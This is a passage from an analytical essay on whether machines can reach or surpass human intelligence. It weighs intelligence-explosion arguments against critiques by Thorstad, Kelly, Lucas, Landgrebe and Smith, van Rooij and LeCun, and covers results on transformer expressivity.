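In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

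Chalmers uses this reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++. It depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above the starting point. There would be no explosion in that case, but the machines would still end up more intelligent than people.

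Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. His example is Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

### Thorstad on whether growth would last

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example is far too weak. The example comes from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns would stay high through a long series of improvements. It also equates skill at designing computers with intelligence, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

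David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the idea that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond us. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and it reached infinity by 2026.

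He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. They kept up the pace only by spending far more money and employing far more researchers.

An advocate of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI systems would themselves supply more research. Suppose the first doubling of their ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do in a given time. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, so growth speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and growth slows down. We can't tell which would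 happen without measuring how steeply returns diminish. AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research their models do, but this is only part of what the calculation needs.

A separate problem is that bottlenecks would slow progress. If AI reduces 90 days of a 100-day research project to almost nothing, the project still takes 10 days, however intelligent the AI becomes. Factories, power stations and mines also take time to build. Kelly adds that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, but would still need some. These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion would take days or weeks. They are much weaker reasons to think that machines would stay at the human level, because slower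 progress could still take them past it.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for much longer. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think human brains are close to them.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that more computing power brings disappointing gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in ratings. But that growth looks linear partly because of the rating scale. Under the usual formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1, so a linear rise in rating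 is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Linear growth in ratings was also enough for chess programs to surpass the world champion. Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say what they are measuring.

### Is there a scale to be higher on?

Kelly thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are more intelligent than people overall. Nor can anyone rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to exceed people on many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a system that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

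The argument for superhuman machines doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. AI Impacts calls a set of AI systems superhuman if together they match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. This definition compares ability task by task and doesn't require one machine to do everything. Systems that matched people at virtually all tasks and far exceeded them at only a few would qualify, so the definition is easier to satisfy than most people's idea of superintelligence.

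Chalmers restates his argument in terms of particular abilities. If systems that are better at programming can create systems that are better still, programming ability would grow with each generation, and so would any ability that rises with it. He gives reasoning as an example and admits that nobody knows how many other abilities would follow. Better programming might improve scientific skill but do little for wisdom. Kelly's objection therefore has some force against the idea that a machine that advances quickly in one area must do so in all of them.

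His point about trade-offs is less convincing, because trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A new car can be faster than an old one and also use less fuel. Similarly, a machine the size of a warehouse could contain a specialist system for each kind of task and another system to choose between them.

Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, since every physical quantity seems to have a limit. For some tasks they are. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will play it better, although a machine can play it faster. But machines already play chess and Go far better than the best humans. Even if intelligence is finite, as Kelly believes, that is no reason to think the limit is at our level.

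### When, at what cost and by which design

None of these arguments implies a date. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021, though he later disowned the estimate. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100. Sutskever spoke of three, five or maybe ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*.

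The cost is just as uncertain. Hinton points out that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing to run identical copies. Kelly doubts that artificial brain tissue would be worth the expense, since people can already make a human in nine months. AI Impacts expects superhuman systems to be worth at least as much as the global labour market, which would justify enormous spending. But it notes that legal or social penalties could outweigh the profits.

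Engineers also learn little from the brain about which design to use. Chalmers thought that machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation could each lead to AI, and he doubted only that programmers would write an AI directly. He also believed in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Researchers have since built language models, which may or may not be extendible in his sense, but the argument from the brain doesn't depend on whether they are.

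## The case that machines cannot reach human intelligence

An argument that no machine will ever match people has to cover machines that nobody has designed yet. The best-known arguments start from a theorem about proof, the unpredictability of living things, or the amount of computation that learning takes.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check a proof without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

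In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could follow, cannot prove some true statement about numbers. He did it by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. In a simplified version of his method, if the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the number 121. A whole proof becomes a very long number, and applying a rule becomes a calculation on such numbers. Whether the system can prove a given formula is therefore a question about numbers, which the system can express. Gödel used this to construct a formula, G, that amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove G.

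G states that the system can't prove G. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because it can do the calculations that check proofs. It could then prove both G and the denial of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means that G is true.

### Lucas's inference

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded from this, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. He reasoned that a machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so someone with enough time and paper could write them all down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The machine can then produce only the truths of arithmetic that this system can prove. If the system is consistent, it has a formula G that the machine can never produce as true. But a person who follows Gödel's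 reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't.

One reply is to give the machine G as an extra axiom. That makes it a different machine, with a different formal system and a new formula it can't prove. Lucas also considered a machine that adds such formulas automatically, without end. However, some finite rule has to generate them, and once that rule is part of the system, there is another formula the system can't prove.

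Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, not all machines at once. Lucas answered that beating one is enough, because anyone who thinks a mind is a machine has to say which machine it is, and he can then look for the formula that machine can't prove.

### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine that can do ordinary arithmetic can also prove that conditional statement. To assert G outright, a person must also know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if a person's mathematical reasoning is such a system, the person can't prove it consistent and has no advantage over the machine.

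Mathematicians are confident that some simple systems are consistent, but Lucas needs to know that a machine that can do all the arithmetic a person can is consistent. People have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a great logician, spent years building a system that he hoped would be a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

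According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but he called these contradictions mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He also argued that an inconsistent machine could end up asserting anything, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. People who contradict themselves still don't believe, for example, that they live on Mars. But a machine could contain a contradiction that it never comes across, or use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

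Lucas also pointed out that Gerhard Gentzen had proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic with methods from outside it. But those methods need to be consistent too, and it isn't clear how people could use methods from outside their own minds to prove that they are consistent. Lucas's last answer was that we may have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all, but having to assume it wouldn't make it true.

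The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty. To construct a system's G, someone has to know the system's rules exactly, and the rules that a human mind follows might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas's argument would then establish only that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does but nobody can understand its specification. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help find the formula. Even if they did, a person would still need to know that the system was consistent.

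C. H. Whiteley suggested that people have similar blind spots. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it consistently.

Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and it led him to believe that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. In the later book, he concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood. This conclusion is more careful than Lucas's, but someone who believes that minds are machines could accept it, because mathematicians might use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, or one that occasionally makes mistakes.

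Lucas's imagined machine also differs from a language model in that it produces only what it has proved. The computer that runs a language model follows exact rules, but the sentences it produces include mistakes and contradictions. Gödel's theorem does not limit which sentences an inconsistent source can produce. A language model can output a system's Gödel formula and the usual argument for believing it, and a person can do no better.

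Lucas argued that minds are not machines, but he did not claim that minds are better overall. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects and admitted that the question they can't answer is "niggling". Even if he was right, a machine could fail to recognise one truth of arithmetic and still be a better scientist than any person.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A more recent argument concerns ordinary human abilities, such as holding a conversation and dealing with an unexpected situation. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a position that they first set out in a 2022 book and revised in 2025. They are materialists, so they don't claim that intelligence requires anything nonphysical. They argue as follows:

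1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely a person living in natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In a complex system, in the technical sense used here, the parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, energy keeps flowing through the whole, and the system evolves, so that even the set of states it could be in changes. In a conversation, for example, people's intentions shift as they talk, and each remark changes the context for the next. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex in this sense, and equations can describe what it does. Landgrebe and Smith think faster computers won't help with complex systems, because the computers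 would still lack an adequate model to run.

They base the mathematical part of their argument on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average roll of a die will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls 6,000 times or 6,000 people roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is an average factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

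Someone who starts with $100 and plays two rounds is equally likely to end up with $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, while a player who won half the rounds has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players win the 56 or more rounds needed to come out ahead. A few enormous fortunes keep the average up, so it is a very poor guide to any one player's result.

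### Why past data carry no guarantee

Statistical theory can guarantee that a trained model will do about as well on new examples as it did in training, but only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, with the same kinds of cases in the same proportions.

Suppose a model answers 95% of routine questions correctly but only 40% of unusual ones. If 90% of the questions are routine, it gets 89.5% right. If circumstances change and 80% of the questions are unusual, the same model gets only 51% right. New kinds of question that were absent from the training data may also turn up. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is always like this, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, and that no sample of past behaviour can therefore be adequate for the future.

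Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a model may still succeed without one. Their own example shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. If a learner recorded the number that each player's wealth was multiplied by in each round, rather than the wealth itself, it would find 1.5 and 0.6 equally often, and could expect the same in future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. Their argument then depends on how regular human life is, and ergodicity alone can't settle that. Human life seems to be quite regular. For instance, most of the words and grammar that people used ten years ago are still in use, and people who learn from experience usually do better than people who don't.

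Landgrebe and Smith also concede that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system, which evolved without the use of mathematics, can cope with a changing world even though all its experience comes from the past and it has no complete model of its surroundings.

They could answer that a brain doesn't have to run a mathematical model, whereas a computer does. But that model doesn't have to be a model of a brain or of the whole world. It can be a set of rules for learning and responding, which may be much simpler than the things the computer learns about. AlphaGo Zero, for example, contained no model of a human champion, which shows that engineers can produce an ability without first modelling the people who have it. It doesn't prove that a machine could cope with a changing world,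 because Go is an easy case whose rules never change.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that language models will fail when testers keep their data secret and constantly renew it, because the models won't cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost every long prompt is a new sequence and models often answer such prompts well. The prediction is more plausible if it is about new kinds of problems. Landgrebe and Smith grant that models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

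They also argue that intelligence depends on unconscious practical know-how, and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. Riding a bicycle seems to be an example. But a robot could learn to ride by trying and falling off, much as children do, without anyone having to put the skill into words.

### Their reply to the physical argument

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does by simulating it. They object that the argument relies on Deutsch's principle, which is only a conjecture, as Deutsch himself accepted.

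Their main objection is that nobody could ever set up the simulation, because it would require the brain's exact starting state and the equations that govern the brain. They put the number of interacting particles at roughly 10²⁶, and the simulation would also have to include the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They don't claim that the result would be uncomputable if someone had all this information.

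This is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's argument requires only a simulation that behaves roughly as a person does. Landgrebe and Smith think intelligence needs the entire system to be working, and they point out that drugs and brain diseases impair intelligence. This shows only that some features of the brain matter. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebral cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school. But nobody knows which features a simulation would need, so making a good one could still take a very long time.

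Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of the paths a non-ergodic system might take, and would not predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either. If a simulated brain responded to each event as the original would, it would be just as intelligent.

### The Ingenia Theorem

A machine as intelligent as a person may be possible in principle but take far too long to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm could behave as people do. They claim to prove that nobody can find such an algorithm by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

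They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and her co-authors call the task AI-by-Learning, and define it with the following terms:

- A situation, s, is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how much detail a situation can contain.
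- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
- D is the distribution from which Ingenia draws examples, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour.
- K is the maximum length of the program that Ingenia can store.

Ingenia has to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm, A, that chooses human behaviours more often than chance would:

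Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A's behaviour is one a person might show. The fraction on the right is the probability that a guess would be, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat guessing. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't eventually shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for every fixed number d. If people might show 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation, a guess is right 5% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², A needs to be right only 5.01% of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, as long as its chance of doing so doesn't shrink that fast either.

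According to the Ingenia Theorem, this task is intractable, which means that no method can do it in time that grows like n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. Intractable problems typically take time that grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is only 10,000 steps, but 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

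Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each label as the behaviour that goes with a situation, then run it many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would almost certainly exist. Otherwise, there would almost certainly be none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

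Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that it is astronomically unlikely that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them rigorously. They consider the real task even harder than Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data. They also argue that engineers can't get around the problem by learning separate abilities and putting them together, because if both steps were fast, the combination would be a fast method for the whole task.

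### Guerzhoy on which distributions the proof covers

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches engineering science at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof covers a different task from the one it is supposed to cover. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and her co-authors introduce the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour and still fail on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance.

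Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics is not specific to human behaviour, so D could instead be labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image recognition. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 is intractable, though this is easy.

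Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can use, such as the legal moves chess players make and the grammar most sentences follow. Guerzhoy notes that a learning method can have a built-in bias towards the patterns that occur, as the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet did. Distributions that nobody can learn include the output of strong ciphers, which is quick to produce with the key but looks random without it.

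A learner may also do well without reproducing the process behind its data. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning models manage complexity through probability. A language model continuing a text encrypted with a strong cipher can do little better than give every character the same probability, but a person without the key can't do better either.

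Defenders of the theorem could answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy considers this reply but doubts that it repairs the proof. Examples that include what people write down along the way may be much easier to learn from. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no machine can learn to predict the result, but that hardly shows that machines fall short of the human level.

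Another answer is that the original paper's appendix explicitly requires a method that works regardless of the distribution. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work under that definition. But the task is then to learn almost anything from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method does that. Van Rooij and Guest maintain their conclusion in a 2026 article, "Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence", which cites the theorem again and still describes AI systems as decoys.

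Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. Proving or disproving this would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Even a corrected theorem would describe how the required computation grows as situations become more detailed, but would not by itself give the amount needed for situations of the size people face.

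Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. The alternative is that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it, and the argument by van Rooij and her co-authors depends on it being false.

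This is a good reply to the claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any means. It is less effective against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples. Children are better evidence against that claim, because after a few years among other people, a child behaves in human ways far more often than chance would predict. Evolution has already shaped children's brains, but this gives them a built-in bias of the kind Guerzhoy describes, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't give a machine a suitable bias.

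### What each argument would rule out

If Lucas's argument were sound, no computer could match a human mind in every respect, however much time engineers had. But the argument concerns a single ability, and it applies only to machines that a formal system can describe. Lucas acknowledged that people might one day build a replica of a human being that no formal system could describe.

Landgrebe and Smith also claim that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, but their reasons support a weaker conclusion, that people will never be able to obtain the models they would need. They accept that a simulation could still be possible in principle. If they are right, nobody will write down a mathematical description of human intelligence and run it. They think the same limit applies to trained networks, because they count these as mathematical models too. To show that, they would need to explain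 why trial and selection could produce an intelligent brain but never an intelligent program.

The Ingenia Theorem, as van Rooij and her co-authors proved it, is a worst-case result. It shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample quickly, if the usual beliefs about hard problems are correct. A similar theorem about human behaviour in particular would be much more damaging, because then training on examples of what people do could never get close to human behaviour in a realistic amount of time. But that theorem would still be about imitation, and a machine can surpass people without behaving like them, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

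## Whether the design of language models sets a ceiling

Even if machines can match people, language models may not be the machines that do it, as LeCun argues. Saying that a design has a ceiling can mean that no weights would let a transformer do some task, that suitable weights exist but training can't find them, or that training could find them but hasn't yet. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

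### The universal approximation theorem

Optimists sometimes say that a neural network can compute anything, and cite a theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989 and that Kurt Hornik and others soon extended. It concerns a network with a single layer of N units between its input and its output:

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the input, σ is a simple fixed function, and the a's, w's and b's are the weights. The theorem applies to any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, some number of units and choice of weights will keep F(x) within that margin of f(x) everywhere in the region.

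Suppose f(x) is x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and σ outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each unit then adds one bend to a line. Ten units can produce a line of ten straight pieces that meets the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and is never more than 0.0025 away from it in that range. But the last piece continues in the same direction beyond 1, so at x = 10 the network outputs 18.1 instead of 100.

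So the theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. It also shows only that good weights exist, not that training will find them or that the network will be small enough to build. And it takes f as fixed in advance, whereas much of what people call intelligence is learning to do something new. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have the same property, and nobody concludes from this that polynomials can be made intelligent in practice.

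### One pass through the layers

Theorems about transformers specifically are more informative. Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone calls out swaps of positions: 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 4, 1 and 2. The ball moves to 3, stays there, moves to 4, goes back to 1 and ends at 2. A person follows the ball one swap at a time.

A transformer that has to answer immediately can't track the cups one swap at a time if there are more swaps than layers. It could take a shortcut, though, because each layer works on the whole text in parallel. The lowest layers could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement of the cups. The next layers could combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of combining, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. But the number of layers is fixed,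 so this method fails if the game is long enough.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a result that covers every other method too. A single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The circuit for a longer input may have more gates, within limits, but not more depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain the reasoning behind such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A small circuit can do the work of each part of a layer, and stacking a fixed number of these gives a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the network rounds its numbers to a realistic length, but David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) proves the same limit for arithmetic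 far more precise than any practical model uses.

TC⁰ includes addition, multiplication and sorting. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't include tracking five cups through any number of swaps, though nobody has proved this. (Four cups are easier, because the rearrangements of four objects have a structure that allows a shortcut.) The universal approximation theorem doesn't contradict this, because it allows a new, larger network for each length of game, while Merrill and Sabharwal ask what one network can do at every length.

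They think the limit comes from the way transformers process a whole text in parallel. Engineers want this parallelism because it makes training on trillions of tokens practical, but any other design that is equally parallel will probably have a similar limit.

The limit matters less for real models because real games are finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a model's maximum input. Combining that many swaps in pairs would take 18 rounds, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers, or about five per round. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves proved in 2025 that transformers can solve tracking problems of this kind if their depth grows in proportion to the number of rounds. So if a model loses track of the ball in a game of ordinary length, it's probably because it didn't learn the shortcut in training, not because of the theorem.

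### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the model doesn't need the shortcut. It can write down where the ball is after each swap: 3, 3, 4, 1, 2. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so even a shallow network can work it out. A thousand swaps take a thousand short lines, and the model uses the same number of layers for each line.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. The table gives the paper's results for an input of length n, except for the last row, which is from Kolaitis and Sengupta.

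| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and nobody has identified a practical problem where it helps |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the game of cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows like a fixed power of n |
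| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can |

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic had established a version of the result in the last row by 2021. Their transformer produces one output for each step of the Turing machine. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each output records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along its tape.

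The difficult part is reading the tape, because the transformer doesn't have one and has to work out what is in the current cell from its own earlier outputs. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. Adding up the moves gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is now at cell 1. The last time it was there, it wrote B, so it must now read B. Attention can add up the earlier moves and then find the most recent output from the same cell.

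The first proofs used simplified forms of attention, which left some doubt about whether the results applied to real language models. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues removed much of that doubt in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), which covers the form of attention these models use.

A transformer that writes out its steps can therefore compute anything a computer can, given enough steps and room to keep them. This doesn't make it intelligent, since the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules, is also Turing-complete. The number of steps can also be too large. If a problem takes n³ steps for an input of length n, the model has to write a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000, which Merrill and Sabharwal accept is probably impractical for a large model.

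### Whether training finds the right weights

The proofs about Turing machines use weights chosen by hand. A real model gets its weights from training, which might never produce the ones used in the proofs, or might produce a rule that works on short problems but fails on longer ones.

Theorists have begun to study what transformers can learn. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) explains that the result of Jiang and colleagues holds even for transformers that an idealised learner could identify from examples of limited length. This is closer to learning than choosing weights by hand, but companies train their models with a different algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a proof that transformers can learn step-by-step reasoning that extends to longer problems. Neither result shows what a commercial model has learned from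 the internet. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field.

Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. But GPT-4 came before companies used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought, so its results are a poor guide to what the design can do.

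### Do errors compound?

LeCun has a simpler argument that long answers must fail. He published it in a 2022 position paper and has repeated it in many talks. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per token, an answer is still correct about 37% of the time after 100 tokens and 0.7% of the time after 500.

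The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, which one of LeCun's slides acknowledges with the words "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The second is that no error can be repaired.

Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model averages one error per 100 steps, but all its errors occur in a tenth of its answers. Then 90% of its 100-step answers contain no error, compared with 37% if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

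How often a model corrects its errors can matter even more than how often it makes them. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and that whenever the answer is off course, each further step has a 20% chance of correcting it. In the long run, the answer is off course 1/21 of the time, so a 500-step answer ends correctly about 95% of the time. If the chance of correction is 1% per step, it ends correctly half the time. If there is no correction, it ends correctly only 0.7% of the time, as before.

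Language models sometimes repair errors by writing that an earlier line was wrong and working it out again. But a method can help and still fail at greater lengths, so the success of written reasoning is not enough to refute LeCun, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* thinks it is. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, is more careful and treats it as an empirical question whether real systems fit LeCun's formula or one with recoverable errors.

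We can also roughly check the formula. If a model writes correct 5,000-token programs 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake, the formula implies an error rate of about one token in 47,000. Either the rate is that low or the model is repairing its mistakes, and in both cases the 1% in the usual example is much too high. LeCun's argument is stronger when a model acts in the world, because it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, the way it can correct a line of algebra.

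One alternative is an energy-based model, the kind LeCun prefers, which gives a complete answer a single score. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) points out that the model therefore makes no series of choices in which errors could build up. But turning the scores into probabilities takes a lot of computation, because it requires a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of just 20 tokens. The system also has to find a good answer to score.

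### LeCun's case for learning from video

LeCun's other objections don't depend on the formula. In the interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he says that intelligent beings can understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that language models can't do these things or can do them only in a primitive way.

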